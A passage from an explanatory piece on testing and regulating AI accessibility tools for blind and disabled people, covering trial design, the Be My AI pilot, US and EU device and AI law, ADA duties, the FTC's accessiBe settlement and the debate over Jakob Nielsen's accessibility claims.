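A crossover trial, in which every participant uses every method, would be a good way to compare AI with the alternatives. For example, 60 blind people could each do 20 reading tasks with an AI app, 20 on a video call with a sighted volunteer, and 20 with whatever they used before, such as a barcode scanner or an older print reader.

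People improve with practice and get tired, so ten participants would use the methods in each of the six possible orders. The researchers would also prepare three equally difficult sets of packets and letters and rotate them between the methods, so that nobody reads the same label twice.

The main outcome would be the share of tasks in which the participant is ready to act on a wrong critical detail. The researchers would also record correct answers, effort, privacy and total time, including the wait for a volunteer. Participants would then choose which method they would use next time for each kind of task. Someone might reasonably choose the AI to read their mail even if the volunteer made fewer mistakes.

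With 1,200 readings per method, the trial could distinguish an undetected error rate of 6% from one of 2%. If results from the same person are only slightly correlated ($\rho=0.05$), the margin of error on that difference is about two percentage points. The trial would be far too small to distinguish 0.2% from 0.1%, so it couldn't replace the larger accuracy test.

The trial also needs a stopping rule. Suppose the researchers decide beforehand that users may miss mistakes on at most 2% of medicine labels. The first 20 people would each read five labels with the AI, and the researchers would stop that part of the trial if users missed a mistake in seven or more of the 100 readings. The chance of stopping would be about 0.4% if the true rate were 2%, and about 88% if it were 10%. The trial would use dummy labels, but participants should hear about the result quickly because some may have started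 using the app on their own medicines.

No published trial seems to have compared all three methods. The closest is probably *Comparison of the Effectiveness of Smart Vision Glasses* (Gogate, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), in which 29 blind students in India walked an indoor and an outdoor route, both with a cane alone and with a cane plus glasses that announce obstacles. The glasses cut average collisions from 4.3 to 2.0 indoors and from 1.6 to 0.6 outdoors, but the students took 11% longer indoors and 8% longer outdoors.

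This is encouraging, but the design has a serious weakness. Gogate and colleagues call it a crossover, yet they describe students walking with only the cane first and using the glasses later, so some of the improvement may come from knowing the route.

One result also contradicts the others. In a separate yes-or-no record, students hit an obstacle on about 10% of outdoor walks with the cane and 60% with the glasses. The researchers may have coded it backwards, since an average of 1.6 collisions per walk with the cane is hard to reconcile with 90% of those walks having none.

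Such comparisons are rare. *Artificial intelligence innovations in low vision rehabilitation* (Karikari, Ampong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of AI for people with low vision. Only four measured a result for users, and none used a validated questionnaire on quality of life or everyday vision. In one of the four, people with sign-reading glasses took more direct routes but needed about 129 seconds longer. Researchers who hadn't chosen their main outcome in advance could have called this result a success or a failure.

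Older research mostly compared the same people before and after they had the tool. Nguyen, Koopman and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial vision*, gave questionnaires to 20 patients before and after they used an OrCam reading device. *Improvement in Patient-Reported Quality of Life Outcomes in Severely Visually Impaired Individuals* found that 69 people reported better quality of life after using Aira's human interpreters, regardless of how many minutes they had used. Perhaps knowing that help was available was enough, but people who expect to feel better often report that they do, and it is hard to tell these explanations apart without a comparison group.

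### What the Be My AI pilot measured

Before Be My AI was released, nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested it from March to early August 2023, according to OpenAI. In July, the Be My Eyes chief executive told the National Federation of the Blind that the testers had held more than 7,000 AI sessions (Buckley (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Directed by the Blind*). They sent dozens of messages a day about bugs and possible improvements, and got the tool's name changed from "Virtual Volunteer". The app had wrongly told one of Buckley's colleagues that his white cane had a red tip.

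In August, Be My Eyes' *Introducing* (2023) announced that hundreds of iPhone users would soon be able to join. By September, 16,000 testers were requesting an average of 25,000 descriptions a day. Later that month the company began opening the tool to all its iPhone users. Lonergan reports that it did so in batches of 10,000 to avoid overloading the server. This staged release limited how many people had the tool, but not which tasks they could try with it.

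OpenAI published some of the testers' complaints and reported that hallucinations and errors had become noticeably less frequent and less severe. It gave no error rate from the start or end of the pilot, so readers can't tell how large the improvement was. The testers may well have been right that the tool got better, but they were also learning which photos worked, and people often don't report the same fault twice.

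The published accounts also don't report how many mistakes testers missed, or how the AI compared with volunteers on the same tasks. Buckley said more than 90% of volunteer calls were successful, but didn't explain what counted as success. If callers judged success themselves, the figure could include calls in which they heard a wrong date and believed it.

Better measurement wouldn't have taken long. At 25,000 descriptions a day, 3,000 came in about every three hours. If each took two minutes to check, one person could have checked them all in 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of work. Even if only one photo in 100 showed a medicine label, 3,000 of those would have arrived in 12 days. Be My Eyes would have needed the testers' consent and had to ask them to send in medicine labels without relying on the answers.

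Be My Eyes' *Announcing ‘Be My AI,’ Soon Available for Hundreds of Thousands* (2023) warned about hallucinations but gave no error rate. Users needed that rate to decide whether to trust the app with a train time or a recipe.

### Does testing keep help from people who need it?

The strongest reason to release early is that delay leaves some people with no help at all. One of Be My AI's testers told the company that losing the tool would be "an incredible loss".

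Delaying a specialised accessibility app may not protect people, because they can use a general one instead. In Garg and colleagues' survey, 38% of respondents used ChatGPT to identify products. The delay may leave blind people with a chatbot that nobody has tested on their photos.

Releasing the tool in stages, starting with the lowest-risk functions, avoids much of this problem. In the earlier example, each soup tin reading was worth 0.60 and each medicine label reading was worth −11.8. Someone who reads one tin a day would miss out on about 110 units of value if release were delayed by six months. Using the app to read one medicine label a week over the same period would lose them about 307 units. The developer should release the soup-reading function right away and keep testing the medicine one.

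This works only if the app can identify the task. Users can point a camera at anything, so the developer also has to test how often the app recognises a medicine label. The app could then send riskier tasks to a human, or have a human check its answers, until its results are good enough.

Google and Aira have tried something like this with Project Astra, a Google research prototype that describes live video. According to Aira's *Meet Project Astra*, a trained interpreter monitors every call and can step in, and the caller can ask for the interpreter at any time. The programme excludes outdoor navigation and street crossings. *Google and Aira Launch AI Visual Interpreter Pilot Project* (Danielsen, 2025) adds that the interpreter stays silent unless needed and evaluates the AI's performance.

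Having a professional watch the same video as the AI helps users now and could produce a good measure of errors. Constant supervision is expensive, though, so it suits an early stage better than a full release. Aira doesn't share calls with sensitive content, such as prescription details, for AI development. That protects privacy, but developers then learn least about some of the tasks where mistakes are most dangerous. Testers who agreed to share dummy labels could fill that gap.

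### Paying testers and listening to them

Developers should pay disabled people for testing, because it is work. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues gave each participant $100 for two interviews and two weeks of diary entries. If each entry took five minutes, someone who made one a day earned about $30 an hour, while the person who made 62 entries earned about $13. A flat fee therefore pays the most active testers the least per hour. Paying per entry would be fairer in that respect, but might encourage people to photograph things that don't interest them.

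Aira has instead offered one free session a day, of up to ten minutes, to people who let it use their calls to develop AI (Aira). This helps people who would otherwise pay for the minutes, but it doesn't give them any income. In the Project Astra programme, testers have 72 hours after a session to keep it out of AI training, and can't withdraw what they have already shared.

Paying testers also doesn't give them any influence. Danielsen reports that Project Astra's testers must sign a non-disclosure agreement, which could stop them from warning other blind people about a fault. It would be better to let testers help set the acceptable error rates and publish their own account of the results. Gogate and colleagues report that a class teacher and the principal gave consent for their trial, whose participants were as old as 20. Adults should decide for themselves whether to join a trial in which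 they might walk into obstacles.

Developers also need testers who aren't enthusiasts. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues acknowledge that their study missed the perspective of beginners. Someone who has just lost their sight may take worse photos and catch fewer mistakes, but may also benefit the most.

### After release

Users can report only the mistakes they notice. If they notice half and report one in ten of those, 100 reports represent about 2,000 mistakes. Incident reports are good for finding new kinds of failure but poor for estimating how common failures are. To estimate that, the developer could check a random sample of answers each month from users who consent, using the same marking scheme as before release.

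A model update can make earlier test results obsolete. McDonnall notes that Be My AI switched from GPT-4 to GPT-4o in May 2024, so the pilot had tested a model that the app no longer used. GPT-4o was much more advanced, but a better model can still make new mistakes. For example, the old model might misread 20 of 1,000 test labels and the new one only 15, including ten that the old one read correctly. Some of what users had learned about what the app reads well would then no longer be true.

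The developer should therefore compare the two models label by label and look at every critical detail on which the new model does worse. It should also add new photos to each test, in case the old ones have ended up in a model's training data.

None of this is possible unless the developer knows which model it is using. Garg and colleagues could choose a dated version of GPT-4.1 and record it, but Google offered no such version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. A developer that builds on a model without dated versions should rerun its tests on a fixed schedule, because the model may change without the developer knowing.

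## What does the law require?

In the US and the EU, the maker of a general-purpose AI assistant doesn't have to prove that it reads labels correctly before selling it. Stricter rules can apply if the maker sells it for a medical purpose, which in the EU can include compensating for a disability. An organisation that owes disabled people access can use AI to provide it, but only if the result works. It usually can't meet that duty by relying on an app on the disabled person's phone.

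### When software counts as a medical device

Under the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a device is a product intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease or other condition, or to affect the body's structure or function. Regulators judge intended use mainly by the maker's claims, though they can also consider the product's design and how the maker sells it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) counts a magnifying-glass phone app as a device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose.

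The FDA also has categories for disability aids. An "electronic vision aid" turns images into sounds or touch signals for people with impaired vision. A "powered communication system" helps people who can't communicate in the usual ways because of a physical impairment. Makers of both must follow basic rules, such as registering with the FDA and reporting serious injuries, but they normally don't need the agency's clearance before selling their products. A product can lose this exemption if it works in a fundamentally different way from existing ones, as one that uses a generative model might.

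The EU's definition of a medical device includes software intended to compensate for a disability. The maker's label, instructions and advertising determine the intended purpose. General-purpose software falls outside the definition, even when people use it in a hospital.

If software provides information for treatment decisions, an independent assessor normally has to approve it before sale. Most other medical software is in the lowest-risk class, where the makers evaluate the clinical evidence and declare for themselves that the product meets the rules.

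### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats an AI medical device as high-risk if medical device law requires an independent assessment of it. The maker of such a device must manage risks, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and make the product accessible to disabled people. The maker must also state the product's accuracy in the instructions, which would give users the error rates that are missing from Be My Eyes' warnings. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties for medical devices to August 2028 at the latest.

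General-purpose assistants have lighter duties, such as making it clear that the user is dealing with an AI. A description tool can also become high-risk because of what it describes. Reporting that someone is smiling does not make a tool high-risk, but a tool sold to tell blind people whether someone is happy or angry could count as emotion recognition, which the Act lists as high-risk.

A separate EU directive makes companies liable for injuries caused by defective software. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and companies can't limit this liability by contract. A cap like the $10,000 one in Be My Eyes' terms therefore wouldn't apply to a claim under the directive. The directive gives companies a reason to test their tools, but it doesn't require them to show anyone the results before release.

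### One model sold as two products

Suppose a company sells a vision-language model as a chatbot for writing, homework and questions about photos. It then puts the same model in an app called DoseReader, which it advertises as helping blind people take the right dose.

| | Chatbot | DoseReader |
|---|---|---|
| US device law | Not a device | Probably a device, possibly exempt from clearance |
| EU device law | Not a device | Probably a device that needs an independent assessment |
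| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose AI | Probably high-risk |
| Must the maker publish its accuracy? | No | Yes in the EU, once the high-risk duties apply |

The entries for DoseReader include "probably" because the company could argue that the app only passes on what a pharmacist has printed. That argument would be much weaker if the app also told users whether to take a tablet now.

A blind person could photograph the same box with either product and get the same wrong dose. Garg and colleagues' survey showed that many people would rely on AI for this, whatever the maker intended.

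The law therefore gives companies an awkward incentive to forbid people from using their models to read medicine labels and never test this use, because a company that tests it and advertises the results may take on the duties of a device maker. Forbidding the use in the terms helps a company avoid those duties but doesn't guarantee it in the US, where regulators can look beyond a product's stated purpose.

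Canada's standard on accessible and equitable AI, CAN-ASC-6.2, focuses on how AI affects disabled people rather than on a product's medical purpose. Under the standard, organisations should involve disabled people throughout an AI system's life and check its accuracy for them separately. They should also provide ways to complain and an equivalent alternative, such as having a person make or check a decision. The standard is voluntary unless the government makes it a regulation.

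### Can an organisation offer AI instead of a person?

Under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), public bodies must communicate with disabled people as effectively as they do with everyone else. They must provide the aids needed to do this, such as a captioner, an interpreter or a document that works with a screen reader. These aids must arrive in time and protect the person's privacy and independence.

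The rules don't ban AI. Whether an aid is good enough depends on how long, complex and important the communication is, so automatic captions might be fine for a library talk but not for a discussion of surgery.

State and local bodies must also give "primary consideration" to the aid that the disabled person requests. Suppose a deaf woman asks a county hospital for a human captioner before an operation, and the hospital offers automatic captions instead. The hospital would have to show that the captions are equally effective, or that a captioner would be an undue burden or fundamentally change its service. Equal effectiveness would be hard to show if the captions were as inaccurate as those in the mock appointments described earlier.

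A private clinic has more freedom. It should consult the patient but can make the final choice of method, as long as the method works. Captions that lose the word "not" from a doctor's instructions would fail that test too.

Signing avatars are further from meeting the standard. Under the rules, a qualified interpreter must be able to interpret accurately and impartially in both directions, using any specialised vocabulary needed. An avatar that turns speech into signs works in only one direction, even if its signing is clear.

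The organisation has to provide the aid at no extra charge. A hospital would rarely meet its duty by handing a blind patient a paper form and suggesting they photograph it with Be My AI, because that leaves the patient to do the hospital's job.

The European Accessibility Act has applied since June 2025 to many consumer services, including banking, online shops, e-books and phone services. Companies have to make these services perceivable, understandable and usable by disabled people, unless the company is very small or the burden would be disproportionate. They can use AI to do the work, but a shop can't rely on its customers' AI apps instead, because the requirements apply to the shop's own website. The Act doesn't cover medical appointments, so whether a deaf patient gets an interpreter there depends mostly on national law.

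### The US web rule and its new deadlines

A 2024 US Justice Department rule requires state and local governments' websites and apps to meet the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.1, an international set of testable criteria, at the middle level, AA. For example, a visitor must be able to use every control with a keyboard, and images that carry information need a text description. The rule covers content that a government provides through contractors, so a city that buys a chatbot for its website is still responsible for making it accessible.

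Governments serving 50,000 or more people originally had until 24 April 2026 to comply. Four days before that date, the Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) postponed every deadline by a year. The deadline is now 26 April 2027 for larger governments and 26 April 2028 for smaller ones and special districts, such as water authorities. In November 2026, Sims's *Extended ADA Title II deadline demands a focus on procurement* (2026) still treated the extended deadline as current and called it tight.

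AI was one reason for the delay. When the Department of Justice set the original dates, it expected technology to make the work easier. It has since concluded that generative AI "does not yet reliably automate" the repair of inaccessible content at scale. It also warned that governments were using generative AI to produce large amounts of new content that might be inaccessible. Its other reasons included shortages of staff and money, and the risk of lawsuits.

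The National Federation of the Blind objected that the rule was already a compromise after 14 years of consideration. The department accepted that the delay would mean some disabled people had to request accessible documents and wait for them. *Title II Accessibility* points out that governments owe them effective communication in the meantime. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the department has signalled a further review of the requirements, so the dates could change again.

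The rule doesn't apply to private businesses. The ADA still forbids them from discriminating, and disabled customers can sue over inaccessible websites, but the Justice Department hasn't set a technical standard for business websites.

### The accessiBe case

Many businesses have tried to deal with this risk by buying software. In 2019 accessiBe, an Israeli company, began selling accessWidget, an "AI-powered" plug-in that a website owner installs with one line of code. Developers call such products overlays because they change how a page looks and behaves without permanently changing the underlying site. The standard plan cost $490 a year for a site with fewer than 1,000 pages.

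According to the *Complaint* by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accessiBe promised that the plug-in would make any website meet WCAG within 48 hours. A panel of settings for fonts, colours and spacing would immediately meet 30% of the requirements. AI would then handle the other 70%, including keyboard controls, screen reader labels and image descriptions. It would rescan the site every 24 hours to fix anything new.

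The FTC alleged that many sites with the plug-in still had serious barriers. On some, keyboard users got stuck in a search box or couldn't change the month on a reservation form. On one site a screen reader announced a five-star rating as a "previous" button. On another it announced that the dessert menu was selected, then read out the appetizers. On a mortgage calculator, a blind visitor heard only the word "text" where the screen showed a down payment of 20%.

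According to the FTC's complaint, accessiBe's own testers had found errors on nearly all the sites they checked. The FTC also accused the company of passing off advertisements as independent reviews. In one case, accessiBe paid $850 for a review on a design website.

No court ruled on these allegations. The FTC announced the case and a proposed settlement in January 2025, and its commissioners voted 3–0 to finalize the settlement that April. In the FTC's *Decision and Order*, accessiBe neither admitted nor denied the main allegations. It agreed to pay $1 million and to disclose its ties to reviewers. It also has to warn buyers that the plug-in doesn't fix other companies' pages, such as an outside checkout. For 20 years, it can't claim that its automated products make a website meet WCAG or keep it compliant without competent and reliable evidence.

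The payment was small for a company that said on its home page that 167,743 businesses trusted it. If all of them were customers, the payment would come to about $6 per customer. One commenter asked for a larger sum, but the FTC (2025) replied that the order as a whole was comprehensive.

The order lets accessiBe continue to sell the plug-in because the case was about misleading claims, not accessibility. Any refunds go to the businesses that bought the plug-in. A blind customer who couldn't use one of their websites gets nothing from the settlement and would have to take action against that business. The law firm Fredrikson reports that scores of companies using accessiBe have faced lawsuits.

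The case also matters for AI description tools because the general US law against deceptive advertising applies to them too. A maker that advertises 99% accuracy needs evidence for that figure, even if its app isn't a medical device, but it can avoid this requirement by giving no figure.

### When the publisher's AI gets it wrong

On some sites with accessWidget, pictures of filet mignon and bison had the descriptions "Brown bread on white ceramic plate" or "gluten-free item", according to the FTC. A blind diner who photographed one of those dishes with Be My AI might get an equally bad description, but the two mistakes differ in several ways.

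The diner chose Be My AI and knows that it sometimes invents things. But on the restaurant's website, the screen reader reads the alt text in the same voice as the prices, and nothing indicates that a machine wrote it. The diner will probably assume that the restaurant has described its own food correctly, so the chance of noticing the error ($d$ in the earlier formula) is lower than with Be My AI.

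Bad alt text can also be worse than none. If a picture has no description, the screen reader may announce an unlabelled image or read out a file name, so the diner knows to try another tool. The description "Brown bread on white ceramic plate" sounds complete, so the diner has no reason to check further.

The restaurant can also prevent the mistake with much less work. If its menu has 60 pictures and each takes a minute to check, one employee can check them all in an hour. If 200 blind visitors each spend ten minutes checking the dishes that interest them, they spend more than 33 hours in total, and they still lack the restaurant's knowledge of what is on the plate.

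Responsibility also depends on whether the mistake is in the website's alt text or comes from the diner's own app. WCAG requires alt text to serve the same purpose as the image, so a wrong description fails the standard even though an automated checker may detect that a description is there. If the website has to meet WCAG, the publisher is responsible for the failure, whichever product wrote the text. If the diner's own app makes the mistake, any complaint is against the app's maker, whose terms may forbid relying on it for allergens.

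Publishers can still use AI. In *Beyond Alt Text*, the American Foundation for the Blind recommends letting AI suggest descriptions or find images that lack them, with a person as the final author. It also wants platforms to label AI-written alt text and let readers report errors. A label would lead readers to treat the text with some of the caution they already bring to their own apps. Labelled AI descriptions may be the only realistic option for a library with a million old photographs, but a restaurant with 60 dishes can reasonably be expected to have a person write or approve each description.

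### Has accessibility failed?

Jakob Nielsen, a well-known usability specialist, wants AI to do much more than write alt text. In *Accessibility Has Failed*, Nielsen (2024) argued that computers were still slow and unpleasant for disabled people after about 30 years of accessibility work. One reason he gave is that most companies can't afford to test their products with people with each kind of disability, so they ignore the problem or do the minimum needed to pass a checklist. The other is that a screen reader turns a two-dimensional page into a long stream of speech, which he thinks can never work well.

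Nielsen's solution was to have AI generate a different interface for each user. A blind person would get one designed for listening from the start, with shorter text and no visual layout. He expected this in about five years. A year later, in *Hello AI Agents*, he predicted that accessibility would disappear as a concern for web designers, because disabled people would send AI agents to websites instead of visiting them.

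Accessibility specialists were scathing about Nielsen's claim that accessibility has failed. Per Axbom, who has worked in the field for more than 20 years, pointed out that if remaining difficulties are proof of failure, then Nielsen's field, usability, has failed too. Léonie Watson, who is blind, described thinking about the claim while making lunch from groceries bought online, then answering emails and checking an online calendar. She could do all this because people had made those websites accessible.

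There are also more practical objections to an interface that keeps changing. Many people rely on a page being the same as last time. A blind customer who phones for help may find that the adviser is looking at a different page. Developers can't test every version in advance. Axbom also noted that a website would need to know about someone's disability to adapt to it, and that AI could change the meaning of instructions when it rewrites them. The accessibility blogger Hidde added in *Jakob Nielsen's problematic claims about accessibility* that there was no evidence that users wanted such interfaces or that the technology could produce them.

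Nielsen is right that passing a checklist doesn't make a website pleasant to use, and that a listener often needs less text than a reader. His critics also see a role for AI. Hidde cites Watson's observation that language models "effectively made any image on the Web accessible to blind people". Axbom thinks assistants that navigate websites under the user's supervision could help a great deal, without new interfaces.

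The main disagreement is over whether AI should supplement an accessible website or replace it. If an agent books the wrong train, a blind traveller can correct the booking on an accessible website but may be stuck on an inaccessible one. Some agents use the same button labels as screen readers, so accessible design can help agents too.

US law could already allow Nielsen's idea. The web rule lets governments use other methods that provide substantially equivalent or greater accessibility and usability. A city could therefore offer AI-generated interfaces if it showed that they worked at least as well for disabled residents as a site that meets WCAG. It couldn't use the expected arrival of such interfaces by 2029 as a reason to stop work on its current website.

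### Has AI led to cuts?

May feared in *We need to talk about Jakob* that Nielsen had given executives a "convenient fiction" for putting off accessibility work until a future that may never arrive. Deaf organisations have similar worries about captioners and interpreters. But there is little published evidence that AI has led organisations to cut human services or accessible design.

The accessiBe case comes closest, since its customers paid for a product that allegedly didn't do the job. According to the FTC, one company that commented on the settlement said well-meaning website owners who buy ineffective products put off buying effective ones. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how many of accessiBe's customers would otherwise have fixed their websites, and some would probably have done nothing.

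The delay to the web rule shows that optimism about technology can affect policy, though not in the way May feared. The Department of Justice gave governments more time to make their websites accessible, partly because AI had done less of that work than the department had hoped. Governments still have a duty to do it.

Be My Eyes has gained volunteers since it launched its AI, but volunteers cost the company little, so we can't infer much from that growth about what a hospital will do with its interpreting budget.

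Better evidence would come from organisations' records before and after they adopted AI, though even these would need careful reading. Suppose a university books 1,000 hours of human captioning a year, then adopts automatic captions and books 700, while captioning 5,000 hours in total. Far more of its teaching now has captions, but a deaf student whose chemistry class was among the 300 hours that lost human captioning may be worse off. The most useful figure would be the number of people who asked for a human and got AI instead.
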